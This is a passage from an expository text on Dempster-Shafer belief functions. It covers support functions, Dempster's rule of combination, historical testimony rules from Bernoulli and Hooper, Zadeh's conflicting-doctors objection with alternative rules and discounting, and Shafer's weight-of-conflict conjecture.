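States with an empty image have to go before we read off the degree of support. Suppose the owner of a car finds an unsigned note, "It came down last night". With probability 0.6 Betty wrote it and means the limb. With probability 0.2 a child wrote it as a joke, and it could mean anything. With probability 0.2 it comes from a neighbour who never makes mistakes and would mean the garden wall. But the wall is still standing, so the neighbour cannot have written the note. The remaining probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, and rescaling gives support of 0.6 / 0.8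 = 0.75 for the limb. In general, if the states with image A have total probability a and the states with image Θ have total probability t, then

s = a / (a + t).

In Smets's version, without rescaling, the limb would keep its 0.6 and the empty set would hold 0.2.

The focus must not be empty, since an empty focus would support every proposition and its negation alike. Shafer considered a witness who says something we know to be false. Suppose Betty reports that the car is at the bottom of the river while its owner is sitting in the car. If she were reliable, no answer would be possible, so that state is eliminated and "unreliable" gets probability 1. Its image is Θ, so we are left completely ignorant about the limb, however reliable she seemed beforehand. The construction would break down only if her reliability had been certain, because then no state would be left.

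### A witness who is wrong whenever she is unreliable

The form of the result depends on what follows if the witness is unreliable. Suppose we know that whenever Betty is unreliable, what she says is false. The mapping is then

- Γ(reliable) = {limb}
- Γ(unreliable) = {no limb}.

Each state now implies exactly one answer, so belief equals plausibility, at 0.9 for "limb" and 0.1 for "no limb", and the result is an ordinary probability distribution. Shafer warned against concluding from such a result that chance decided whether the limb fell. The probabilities are still about Betty, and they add up to 1 only because her two states imply incompatible answers.

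When a question has more than two possible answers, testimony from a witness who is always wrong when unreliable does not necessarily determine a full probability distribution. If Mrs Johnson is such a witness and there are three suspects, {Tony, Dick} has mass 0.6 and {Smith} has mass 0.4. The probability that her report is true is exactly 0.6, but Tony alone has belief 0 and plausibility 0.6, because the evidence does not divide the 0.6 between him and Dick.

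There are also cases in between. Suppose the 0.1 probability that Betty is unreliable consists of 0.04 for a deliberate lie and 0.06 for not having looked. If she lied, no limb fell, but if she did not look, one may or may not have fallen.

| If Betty is unreliable | Bel(limb) | Pl(limb) | Bel(no limb) | Pl(no limb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She may be right or wrong | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| She lies with probability 0.04, has not looked with probability 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
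| She is always wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the first row is a simple support function. All three rows give a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell, so the substantial assumption is the zero belief in "no limb". Anyone who uses the simple form for a witness with a motive to lie should have a reason to set the probability of a lie at zero.

### No evidence and certainty

When s = 0, every state has the image Θ, and the result is complete ignorance, as in the example of the stranger's coin. Support of 0 for Tony is the same function as support of 0 for Smith, so this function has no unique focus. Barnett avoids the ambiguity by requiring s to be positive and counting complete ignorance as a simple support function with focus Θ.

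When s = 1, all the mass is on A, and *Entropy and Specificity* calls the function a "certain support function". The evidence then rules out every answer outside A but does not distinguish between the answers inside it. If Mrs Johnson's report were certain to be reliable, Smith would have plausibility 0, but Tony would still have belief 0 and plausibility 1.

As s rises from 0 to 1, belief in not-A stays at 0 and its plausibility falls from 1 to 0. A simple support function is an ordinary probability distribution only when s = 1 and the focus is a single answer. Barnett mentions only the condition on the focus, but Betty's testimony meets that condition and still isn't a probability distribution, because it leaves 0.1 uncommitted.

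### Bernoulli's pale suspect

In *The Art of Conjecturing* (the English edition of *Ars Conjectandi*), Bernoulli distinguished evidence that can prove guilt but never innocence from evidence that can prove either. In his example of the second kind, someone stabs a man in a crowd, and trustworthy observers testify that the killer wore a black cloak. Four men in the crowd, including Gracchus, are wearing one. The cloak proves Gracchus guilty in one case and innocent in the three where another man did it. Because every case proves either guilt or innocence, this mixed argument gives ordinary probabilities, 1/4 for guilt and 3/4 for innocence.

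Gracchus then turns pale under questioning. The states are now the possible causes of his pallor:

- Γ(guilty conscience) = {guilty}
- Γ(any other cause) = {guilty, innocent}.

Bernoulli calculated the weight of a pure argument like this one as he would a player's share in a game of chance. If it proves the point in β of α equally easy cases and proves nothing in the rest, its weight is

(β × 1 + (α − β) × 0) / α = β/α.

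He gave no figures for the pallor. If a guilty conscience accounted for 4 cases in 10, the degree of support would be 0.4 for guilt and 0 for innocence.

His rules also cover doubt about whether the argument exists. Suppose the light was poor and there is only a 0.8 probability that Gracchus turned pale. The support for guilt falls to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the support function is still simple. The same doubt about the colour of the killer's cloak would give 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 for guilt and 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 for innocence. These add up to 0.8 rather than 1, so even a mixed argument stops being additive once its existence is in doubt.

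Dempster knew this chapter before he published his general construction, because he wrote the preface to Sung's (1966) English translation, *Translations from James Bernoulli*, which was made at Harvard. In it he discussed Bernoulli's theorem on repeated trials but did not mention pure arguments, so the preface is no evidence that he took the idea from Bernoulli. Shafer first came across Bernoulli's non-additive probabilities in Sung's translation, when he attended a seminar on the history of probability at Princeton.

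The pallor is a less convincing example of simple support than Betty's testimony. We can judge Betty's reliability from what she and similar witnesses have said about other matters, without any opinion about the limb. But only the murderer can have a guilty conscience about this stabbing, so anyone who gives a guilty conscience probability 0.4 has already given guilt a probability of at least 0.4. Bernoulli admitted that one can hardly ever count the cases outside games of chance, and he proposed estimating their numbers from past outcomes. For Gracchus, that would mean looking at earlier suspects who turned pale under questioning. If we knew which of them were guilty, we could use the proportion who were guilty as an ordinary probability of his guilt, whatever had caused the pallor.

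## Combining independent sources of evidence

Most questions involve several pieces of evidence, and a degree of belief should reflect all of them. Dempster combines the separate sources into one larger source and applies the one-source formulas to it, so he needs no new definition of belief.

### From two sources to one

In the burglary example, Mrs Johnson's report points to {Tony, Dick} and is reliable with probability 0.6. Suppose a cashier, whose report is reliable with probability 0.7, adds that the burglar had a beard. Tony and Smith have beards, but Dick does not. Each witness is either reliable or not, which gives four pairs of states. If the witnesses' reliabilities are independent, the probability of each pair is the product of the probabilities of its two states. When both witnesses are reliable, both reports are true, and only Tony fits both.

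| Mrs Johnson | Cashier | Probability | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.42 | {Tony} |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.18 | {Tony, Dick} |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.28 | {Tony, Smith} |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.12 | Θ |

Belief in Tony's guilt is now 0.42, although neither witness alone gave it any support. Dick's plausibility is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30 and Smith's is 0.40.

In general, two sources over the same question space combine into a source with

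- state space X = X₁ × X₂, the set of all pairs (x₁, x₂)
- source probability μ(x₁, x₂) = μ₁(x₁) × μ₂(x₂)
- mapping Γ(x₁, x₂) = Γ₁(x₁) ∩ Γ₂(x₂).

Dempster justified intersecting the two images by arguing that a state is consistent with an answer exactly when its image contains that answer. A pair of states is therefore consistent with an answer exactly when both images contain it. The same construction works for any number of sources.

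The mass formula follows by grouping the pairs. A pair has image A when the first state has some image B, the second has some image C, and B ∩ C = A. The probability of all such pairs is

M(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

The pairs that have no answer in common have total probability κ = M(∅), which is the conflict between the sources. Removing them and rescaling, as for a single source, gives Dempster's rule:

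m(A) = M(A) / (1 − κ) for every nonempty A.

If κ = 1, no pair remains and the rule gives no result.

### Why commonalities multiply

Neither belief nor plausibility nor mass has a simple product rule. Dempster found a fourth quantity that does. The commonality Q(A) is the probability of the states whose image contains every answer in A or, in terms of mass, the total mass on focal sets that contain A. An intersection contains A exactly when both of its parts do, so before rescaling

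Q(A) = Q₁(A) × Q₂(A).

Rescaling divides the product of the commonalities for a nonempty A by 1 − κ. For a single answer, commonality and plausibility are equal, because an image overlaps {Tony} exactly when it contains Tony. The plausibilities of single answers therefore also multiply, with the same division by 1 − κ.

The masses can be recovered from the commonalities by adding and subtracting. With three answers a, b and c, the mass on {a} before rescaling is

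M({a}) = Q({a}) − Q({a, b}) − Q({a, c}) + Q(Θ).

For Tony, the products are 1 for {Tony}, 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 for {Tony, Dick}, 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for {Tony, Smith} and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for Θ. The formula gives 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.42, as in the table. Someone who expects more evidence can store the commonalities, multiply them by those of each new source as it arrives, and compute the masses only at the end.

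### Witnesses who agree, and Hooper's two rules

Suppose that Betty says a limb fell on Shafer's car and a neighbour, Bill, says the same, each with reliability 0.9. The image of a pair of states is {limb} unless both witnesses are unreliable, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The combined support is 0.99. For any two simple support functions with the same focus, the degree of support is

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂).

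The uncommitted shares multiply, so their logarithms add, which is why Shafer measured the weight of evidence by a logarithm.

This formula is almost three centuries older than Shafer's book. In 1699 Hooper explained it with money in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*. A reporter whose word has 5/6 of full certainty tells a man that he has been given £1,200. Hooper counted this as equal to being certain of £1,000, with £200 missing. A second reporter of the same credibility supplies 5/6 of the missing amount, which leaves 1/36 of the whole in doubt and brings the total to 35/36. A third raises it to 215/216. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, dated the rule to the 1680s and used it as his simplest example of combining evidence without Bayesian methods.

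Hooper had a different rule for successive reporters, each of whom repeats what the one before told him. Their credibilities multiply, so two reporters with credibility 5/6 each give a combined credibility of 25/36. If each transmission has credibility 100/106, the combined credibility falls to about one half after twelve transmissions, just as a sum due in twelve years has a present value of about half its amount at 6 per cent interest.

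Shafer pointed out that both rules are special cases of Dempster's. The case of successive reporters requires a finer set of possible answers. If Bill reports that Betty said a limb fell, each answer must specify whether she said it and whether a limb fell, which makes four possible answers. If Betty is reliable, the evidence rules out the answer that she said it and no limb fell. If Bill is reliable, she did say it. The evidence guarantees that a limb fell only when both are reliable, so the belief that one fell is the product of their reliabilities, 0.81.

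Hooper then combined the two rules. If a story's certainty has fallen to one half after passing through a chain of reporters, ten such chains that agree raise it to 1023/1024. This is correct only if the chains are independent. If all ten start with the same reporter, the certainty cannot exceed that reporter's reliability.

### Witnesses who contradict each other

Now let Bill say that no limb fell, again with reliability 0.9.

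| Betty | Bill | Probability | Image | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.81 | ∅ | none |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.09 | {limb} | 9/19 |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.09 | {no limb} | 9/19 |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.01 | Θ | 1/19 |

They cannot both be reliable, so the conflict is 0.81 and the other three pairs share the remaining 0.19. After normalization, belief is about 0.47 on each side, with about 0.05 uncommitted. The probability that Betty is reliable falls from 0.9 to 9/19 because Bill's testimony contradicts hers. Either witness alone would leave 0.1 uncommitted, so the combined result resembles strong, balanced evidence more than no evidence.

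With support s₁ for a proposition and s₂ against it, the belief in it is

s₁(1 − s₂) / (1 − s₁s₂).

Whether to divide by 1 − s₁s₂ depends on what s₁ and s₂ describe. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, built a simulation in which a source either has decisive evidence and is correct, or has none. Two opposing sources cannot both have decisive evidence, so the program discarded and replaced every draw in which both did. With s₁ = 0.8 and s₂ = 0.3, the formulas with this division give a belief of 0.737 and a plausibility of 0.921, and the simulated frequencies were 0.736 and 0.921.

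The same paper gives a case in which rescaling would be wrong. One search looks for passages that support a claim and finds one with probability 0.8, while an independent search for contradicting passages succeeds with probability 0.3. Both searches can succeed at once, so no outcome has to be discarded, and the probability of finding only support is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The simulations confirm the arithmetic of each model, but the user still has to decide which model fits the case. The choice affected the results when Tammet and colleagues tested the rules with even-odds bets in the setting with decisive sources. A player who used the rescaled belief gained an average of 0.171 bits of log wealth a round, where one bit is a doubling of wealth, while a player who left out the rescaling lost 0.068.

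### Properties of the rule

The order of combination does not matter. Multiplication and intersection give the same result in any order and grouping, and rescaling only divides all the masses by the same number, so we can rescale after each step or once at the end.

A source whose mapping always gives Θ changes nothing, because Γ₁(x₁) ∩ Θ = Γ₁(x₁). For example, testimony from someone who admits to knowing nothing about the limb does not affect the belief that it fell.

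Counting Betty's testimony twice wrongly raises support from 0.9 to 0.99, and counting it a third time raises it to 0.999. The error comes from multiplying the probabilities as if the counts were independent. This gives probability 0.09 to the pair in which Betty is reliable on the first count and unreliable on the second, which is impossible because her state is the same both times. Only the two pairs in which her states match are possible, and with their correct probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, support stays at 0.9.

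Conditioning is a special case. Learning that a proposition R is true amounts to receiving a source whose image is always R, and combining with it replaces each image Γ(x) by Γ(x) ∩ R. An image that has lost its answers outside R still meets A exactly when it met A ∩ R before, so

Pl(A given R) = Pl(A ∩ R) / Pl(R).

In the army camp, R is {2, 3} once the attacker sees that post 1 is empty. The plausibility of post 3 becomes (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, the value found earlier by removing soldier 3. Dempster also noted an alternative method, which conditions each compatible probability separately and gives intervals at least as wide as his own.

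Combining an ordinary probability distribution with any other source gives another ordinary probability distribution. If each image of a source is a single answer, its intersection with an image from another source is either that answer or empty, so no combined mass can fall on a larger set. More generally, Dempster showed that if belief and plausibility are equal for a proposition, they remain equal for it after any combination. A full prior therefore makes them equal for every proposition, whatever evidence is added later.

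### Bayes' theorem as a combination

When one source is a prior distribution P, the mass on a single answer s before rescaling is P(s) × Pl₂({s}), where Pl₂({s}) is the total mass of the other source's images that contain s. After rescaling, the result matches Bayes' theorem whenever these plausibilities are proportional to the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the observation under each answer.

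Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, give the example of a medical test for Covid-19. One person in ten has the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 20% of those who do not. They rescale the likelihoods 0.9 and 0.2 to add up to 1, which gives masses of 9/11 and 2/11, and combine these with the prior. The probability of infection after a positive test is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 1/3, the same result as Bayes' theorem gives.

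Dempster's rule provably gives the same result as Bayes' rule for any number of independent observations if the first source is the prior and every other source is a set of rescaled likelihoods. Combining posteriors instead would count the prior repeatedly, because each posterior already contains it. For example, if the prior for a hypothesis is 0.2 and three separate observations give posteriors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the correct probability given all three observations is 0.727, but combining the three posteriors with Dempster's rule gives 0.14.

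Their theorem also states the converse, that only rescaled likelihoods produce agreement, but this holds only if every source must put all its mass on single answers. For example, a simple support function with mass 7/9 on infection and 2/9 on Θ gives the two answers plausibilities of 1 and 2/9. These are in the same ratio as 0.9 and 0.2, so combining it with the prior also gives 1/3.

### What independence requires

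The strongest assumption in the construction is the product probability, which treats the sources as independent. Dempster called independence a concept "whose real world meaning is not so easily described as its mathematical definition" and explained it through examples. Opinions from people with overlapping experience are not independent, but measurements by different observers on different equipment often are. Repeated measurements by one observer on one instrument may be too, because what matters is whether the errors are independent.

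For witnesses, this means that independence is about their reliability, not their statements. Two honest people who watched the same tree limb fall will say the same thing, and their agreement doesn't show that they are dependent. Independence fails when something could make both of them unreliable at once.

Suppose neither Betty nor Bill saw the limb and both heard about it from the gardener. The gardener is reliable with probability 0.95, and Betty and Bill each pass on his word reliably with probability 0.95. By Hooper's rule for successive reporters, each report supports the claim about the limb to degree 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Combining the two reports as if they were independent gives 0.990, which is too high because both depend on the gardener. The three independent sources are the gardener, Betty and Bill. The claim has support when the gardener and at least one of the other two are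 reliable, which has probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²) = 0.948. Tammet and colleagues get the same number from a general formula for two lines of reasoning that share uncertain premises. If the lines hold with probabilities c₁ and c₂, and the shared premises with probability s, at least one line holds with probability c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s.

Shafer generally recommended this kind of re-sorting for dependent evidence, and showed it by example in a 1984 paper that an artificial intelligence conference rejected. In his 1976 book, he called for "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" and a set of possible answers fine enough to express how they interact. He later illustrated the second requirement by adding a clue that the burglar was tall to Holmes's evidence of an inside job. If an insider might have had a stool to stand on, height and access are connected, and the set of answers has to distinguish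 cases with a stool from cases without one.

Many readers found this too vague. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory has a formal method for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesian conditioning requires the same kind of judgement, because someone must first decide to apply the method. He is right that judgement is needed, since a joint distribution determines whether two events are independent, but a person has to choose the distribution. The gardener example shows that belief functions can use a joint distribution over the states in the same way. Seidenfeld's complaint still has force in practice, because the product formula makes it easy to combine sources without asking what they share.

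### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule has drawn more replies than any other. Suppose two doctors examine a patient. One gives probability 0.99 to disease a and 0.01 to meningitis, and the other gives 0.99 to disease b and 0.01 to meningitis. Their diagnoses agree only when both are meningitis, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales 0.0001 to 1, which makes meningitis certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

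Both doctors give ordinary probabilities, so the example doesn't involve ignorance or sets of answers. Bayes' theorem would give the same result from a prior of 1/3 on each disease and likelihoods in these proportions. The first doctor gives c a probability of exactly 0, and the second does the same for a. If both are right to exclude these diseases, meningitis is certain. But the result is very sensitive to these zeros. If each doctor instead gives 0.98 to the favoured disease and 0.01 to each of the others, a change of only 0.01 in the inputs, Dempster's rule gives 0.497 to a and 0.497 to c, and belief in b (meningitis) falls from 1 to 0.005.

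Xu and colleagues trace another complaint to the same cause. One source gives mass 0.6 to {a}, 0.3 to {b} and 0.1 to {a, b}, and another gives 0.9 to {c} and 0.1 to Θ. Combining them returns the first source's masses unchanged, so the strong evidence for c has no effect. They defend this result by arguing that the first source excludes c completely and the rule treats every source as fully reliable.

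Wilson (1993), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, showed that two fairly simple assumptions about combination determine Dempster's rule. Critics of the rule therefore have to reject one of these assumptions or change the rule's inputs.

### Keeping or moving the conflict

Smets would leave the conflict on the empty set. Combining the doctors' opinions then gives a mass of 0.9999 on ∅ and 0.0001 on {b}, from which the user can see that something is wrong but not which treatment to choose. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, gave this version a separate justification, based on the principle that one should commit no more belief than the evidence requires.

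However, the mass on the empty set, m(∅), is an imperfect warning signal. Suppose two people each give probability 1/6 to every face of a die. They agree completely, yet their conflict is 5/6, because two independent draws from their distributions usually give different faces. A large m(∅) can therefore come from spread-out probabilities as well as from contradiction.

Ronald Yager proposed assigning the conflicting mass to Θ, which treats contradiction as ignorance. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) adopts his rule because training a network with Dempster's would require an artificial limit to keep 1 − κ away from zero. For the doctors, Yager's rule gives b belief 0.0001 and plausibility 1, while a and c each have belief 0 and plausibility 0.9999. The rule discards almost all the doctors' information, including their shared opinion that meningitis is unlikely.

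The result of Yager's rule also depends on the order in which the evidence is combined. Suppose Betty and Bill each support the limb to degree 0.9, and a third witness, Carol, denies it to degree 0.9. Combining Betty with Bill first and adding Carol last gives the limb a belief of 0.099. Combining Betty with Carol first and adding Bill last gives 0.828. Dempster's rule gives 0.908 either way.

Another option is to drop the assumption that all the sources can be trusted. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) describes Dempster's rule as a tool for distinct and reliable sources. It also describes a rule of Smets's that assumes only that at least one source is reliable, and takes the union of the images instead of their intersection. For the two doctors, this rule gives mass 0.9801 to {a, c}, 0.0099 each to {a, b} and {b, c}, and 0.0001 to {b}. This is a sensible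 summary when at least one doctor is right, but a union is never smaller than the sets it combines, so even sources that agree can't narrow the answer beyond what a single source supports.

### Discounting each source

Shafer's own remedy is to discount each source before combining. A discount of 10% multiplies every mass by 0.9 and adds 0.1 to the mass on Θ. In terms of the mapping, this gives each doctor an extra state, with probability 0.1, in which the diagnosis is no guide to the disease. The first doctor's masses become 0.891 on {a}, 0.009 on {b} and 0.1 on Θ, and the second doctor's are the same with c in place of a. The products, before rescaling, are

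- {a}: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891, and the same for {c}
- {b}: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019
- Θ: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

They add up to 0.19. Dividing by this total gives about 0.47 to a, 0.47 to c and 0.01 to b, and leaves 0.05 uncommitted. This is nearly the same result as for the two contradicting witnesses. The following table compares the treatments.

| Treatment of the two doctors | Bel(b) | Pl(b) | Bel(a or c) |
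|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conflict left on ∅ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Conflict moved to Θ (Yager) | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |
| Union of images | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| 10% discount, then Dempster's rule | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.937 |

The choice of 10% hardly affects the conclusion. A discount of 1% reduces belief in meningitis to 0.015, and b has more belief than a and c only if the doubt about each doctor is below roughly 1 in 10,000, which is more trust than most people would place in a diagnosis. Discounting also fixes the example in which strong evidence for c had no effect, since c gets a belief of 0.30 when both sources are discounted by 10%.

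Xu and colleagues, who favour their own combination rule, object that discounting is not probabilistic. This objection is hard to maintain under Dempster's construction, where the discount is the probability of an additional state in the source. Choosing the discount is a more practical difficulty. It should reflect how much we trusted each doctor before comparing the diagnoses. When the diagnoses conflict, rescaling already lowers that trust, here from 0.9 to about 0.47 for each doctor, so choosing a larger discount because of the conflict counts the disagreement twice.

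## Breaking a body of evidence into simple support functions

Dempster's rule combines several simple items of evidence into one belief function. Shafer also wanted to recover the simple items from a given belief function. To do this, he needed a measure of strength that adds up as evidence accumulates.

### Weight of evidence

When independent witnesses support the same proposition, their uncommitted shares multiply, so the logarithms of those shares add. Shafer therefore defined the weight of evidence of a simple support function with degree of support s as

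weight = −ln(1 − s).

Betty's testimony about the limb has weight −ln 0.1 = 2.303, and so does Bill's. Together they have weight 4.605, which gives support of 1 − e^(−4.605) = 0.99. Support of 0.5 has weight 0.693. Certainty has infinite weight, so no finite number of fallible witnesses can produce it.

According to *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), Shafer required the weights of entirely distinct bodies of evidence to add. The logarithm is the only continuous function consistent with both this requirement and the formula for agreeing witnesses, apart from a change of unit.

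Weights also describe opposing evidence. If independent items of total weight v support a proposition and items of total weight u support its negation, Dempster's rule gives the proposition a belief of

(e^v − 1) / (e^v + e^u − 1).

Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, repeats an example of Shafer's in which strong evidence supports a defendant's guilt to degree 0.9, while a friend's alibi supports his innocence to degree 0.1. The corresponding weights of evidence are 2.303 and 0.105. Combining the two lowers belief in guilt only from 0.9 to 81/91, or about 0.89, and gives a belief in innocence of 1/91.

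### Separable belief functions

A belief function is separable if it is the combination of one or more simple support functions. The evidence of Mrs Johnson and the cashier is an example, since it combines support of 0.6 for {Tony, Dick} with support of 0.7 for {Tony, Smith}. Whether we can recover the witnesses from the combined numbers is less obvious, because different sets of witnesses can produce the same function. Cuzzolin lists three ways in which this happens:

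- An extra witness with nothing to report changes nothing.
- Witnesses with the same focus can merge or split. Support of 0.99 for the limb could come from Betty and Bill at 0.9 each, from two witnesses at 0.8 and 0.95, or from one at 0.99.
- Answers that the evidence has already excluded make no difference to a focus. If we know for certain that Dick was abroad, Mrs Johnson's report has the same effect as one that names Tony alone.

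The third case depends on the core of the belief function, which is the union of its focal sets. The core contains every answer the evidence leaves possible, and here it is {Tony, Smith}.

Shafer proved that there are no other ambiguities. A separable belief function that does not represent complete ignorance has exactly one decomposition in which every item has positive support, all the foci are different, and every focus lies inside the core. This is its canonical decomposition.

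The weights in that decomposition determine the commonalities. A simple support function with focus F gives A a commonality of 1 if F contains every answer in A, and 1 − s if it does not. Multiplying over all the items gives e^(−V(A)), where V(A) is the total weight of the items whose focus does not contain A. Dempster's rule then divides by 1 − κ. Shafer measured the internal conflict by W = −ln(1 − κ), so dividing by 1 − κ is the same as multiplying by e^W, and

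Q(A) = e^(W − V(A)) for every nonempty A.

When Betty says that a limb fell and Bill denies it, only Bill's testimony counts against {limb}, so V({limb}) = 2.303. The internal conflict is −ln 0.19 = 1.661. The formula gives e^(1.661 − 2.303) = e^(−0.642) = 0.526, or 10/19, which matches the plausibility of a fallen limb found earlier. Zhang (1986), in *Weights of Evidence and Internal Conflict for Support Functions*, describes V(A) as the total weight of evidence impinging on A. For a single answer, this is the weight of evidence against that answer. For larger sets the word "against" is imprecise, since testimony that names Tony counts towards V({Tony, Smith}) although it implies that Tony or Smith did it.

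For a question with two answers, every belief function that leaves some mass uncommitted is separable. Suppose Betty lies with probability 0.04 and has not looked with probability 0.06. Her testimony gives mass 0.9 to "limb", 0.04 to "no limb" and 0.06 to Θ. Two independent witnesses would give the same masses if one supported "limb" to degree 0.9375 and the other supported "no limb" to degree 0.4. But Betty is the only witness, so a canonical decomposition need not describe the evidence actually received.

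An ordinary probability distribution cannot be broken into simple support functions unless it makes one answer certain. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, suggests leaving a small mass ε uncommitted even for a coin that seems fair, because no real coin is perfectly balanced. With ε = 0.01, the resulting belief function is equivalent to two opposing items of evidence, each of weight 3.9. With ε = 0.001, each weight is 6.2. As ε shrinks to zero, both weights grow without limit. Shafer concluded that exact chances are idealisations that no finite body of evidence can produce.

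### Refining the question

Shafer hoped that if we examined any body of evidence in enough detail, we could break it into items each as simple as the testimony of one of Hooper's witnesses. We may also need to refine the question space, which means splitting some of its answers into finer ones. For example, the question whether there is life around the star Sirius has the answers "yes" and "no", and we can split "no" into "there are planets but no life" and "there are no planets".

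A belief function on the finer list determines one on the original list, because every proposition about the original answers is also a proposition about the finer ones. Shafer called a belief function a support function if it can be obtained this way from a separable function on some refinement. He proved that a belief function is a support function exactly when its core has positive mass.

Suppose the police find a torn note about the bank burglary that reads "The burglar was b…". With probability 0.3 the missing word is "big" and the writer knew what he was talking about, and with probability 0.3 the same is true of "bearded". With probability 0.4 the writer knew nothing. Write a for Dick, b for Tony and c for Smith. As only Tony and Dick are big, and only Tony and Smith have beards, the masses are

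m({a, b}) = 0.3, m({b, c}) = 0.3, m(Θ) = 0.4.

This function is not separable. If independent items produced it, some combination of reliable witnesses would have the image {a, b}, and another would have the image {b, c}. Because the items are independent, all the witnesses from both combinations would be reliable together with positive probability, and their image would be {b}. So {b} would have positive mass, but it has none.

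The same reasoning shows that whenever two focal sets of a separable function overlap, their intersection is also a focal set. Cuzzolin presents this as a simple check for separability, but it can only rule separability out. For masses on {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} and Θ alone, the exact condition is

m({b}) × m(Θ) ≥ m({a, b}) × m({b, c}).

Masses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, in that order, pass Cuzzolin's check and fail this condition.

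The torn note does give a support function, because its core, Θ, has mass 0.4. To find a refinement that works, we can split Tony into b₁, "Tony did it and the word is 'big'", and b₂, "Tony did it and the word is 'bearded'". Suppose we have two independent items of evidence, one supporting {a, b₁} and the other {b₂, c}, each to degree 3/7. These foci have no answer in common, so Dempster's rule removes the case in which both items are reliable, which has probability 9/49. The other cases have probabilities 12/49, 12/49 and 16/49, which rescale to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If we stop distinguishing b₁ from b₂, we get back the masses of the torn note.

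We should combine the two items before merging b₁ and b₂. Otherwise the foci overlap in b, and Tony gets a mass of 9/49 that the note does not justify, because the shorter list of answers cannot represent the contradiction between the two items.

A similar split works for any belief function with positive mass on its core. We give each focal set its own version of every answer it contains, so that no two focal sets overlap. This only partly fulfils Shafer's hope, because the actual evidence is one torn note with one missing word, not two witnesses with support 3/7 each. After the refinement, we get the right numbers by imagining two contradictory witnesses and discarding the case in which both are right.

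### The weight-of-conflict conjecture

The conjecture behind Shafer's book is about how refinement affects the weights. Suppose one witness says an oak limb fell on the car, another says it was an elm limb, and each report gives its claim support 1/3. Combining the reports and rescaling gives each kind of limb belief 1/4 and leaves 1/2 uncommitted. If we ask only whether a limb fell, the result is the same as from a single item of evidence that supports a fallen limb to degree 1/2.

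| | Limb or no limb | Oak, elm or no limb |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that some limb fell | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Internal conflict W | 0 | 0.118 |
| Total weight against "no limb" | 0.693 | 0.811 |

The finer list shows a conflict that was not visible in the coarser one, and the evidence against "no limb" is heavier than it seemed. Shafer conjectured that refinement never reduces these weights. He could not prove it, but he showed that it would follow from a more general statement, the weight-of-conflict conjecture. Under this conjecture, if two separable functions over the same answers satisfy Q₁(A) ≥ Q₂(A) for every A, then W₁ ≤ W₂. Lower commonalities usually mean more specific evidence, which we would naturally expect to conflict more.

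Zhang proved the claim about refinement without assuming the conjecture. Let S be a separable function carried over unchanged to a finer list of answers, and let T be any separable function on that list that agrees with S about every proposition built from the focal sets of S. Zhang showed that S has no more internal conflict than T and no more total weight against any proposition.

His proof is by induction on the number of simple items in S. Let F be the focus of one of them. We condition both S and T on F. That item then contributes nothing, so the conditioned S has fewer items than before, and by the induction hypothesis it has no more conflict than the conditioned T. Conditioning on F adds −ln(1 − Bel(not-F)) to the conflict, which is the same amount for both because S and T give not-F the same degree of belief. Weights of conflict add from one combination to the next, so subtracting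 this amount from both sides gives the inequality for the original functions. The result for the weights follows from V(A) = W − ln Q(A), because S has commonalities at least as large as those of T.

Zhang could then define internal conflict for every support function, separable or not, as the greatest lower bound of the conflicts in its separable refinements. The torn note's internal conflict is at most −ln(40/49) ≈ 0.203, the conflict in the refinement above. By his theorem, the new definition agrees with the old one for separable functions.

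He left the general conjecture open. Shafer wrote in 2016 that Zhang had proved its main point, which is true of the part about refinement. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical publications, lists five works that cite Zhang's paper, and none of their titles indicates a proof or refutation of the conjecture.

The general conjecture is false, however, and a counterexample needs only three possible answers, a, b and c. The first function combines three items of evidence, with support of 0.5 for each of {a}, {b} and {c}. The second combines six items, with support of 0.2 for each single answer and 0.5 for each pair.

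| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on each single answer | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Mass on each pair | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mass on Θ | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Commonality of each single answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Commonality of each pair | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Commonality of Θ | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Probability left before rescaling, 1 − κ | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Internal conflict W | 0.693 | 0.446 |

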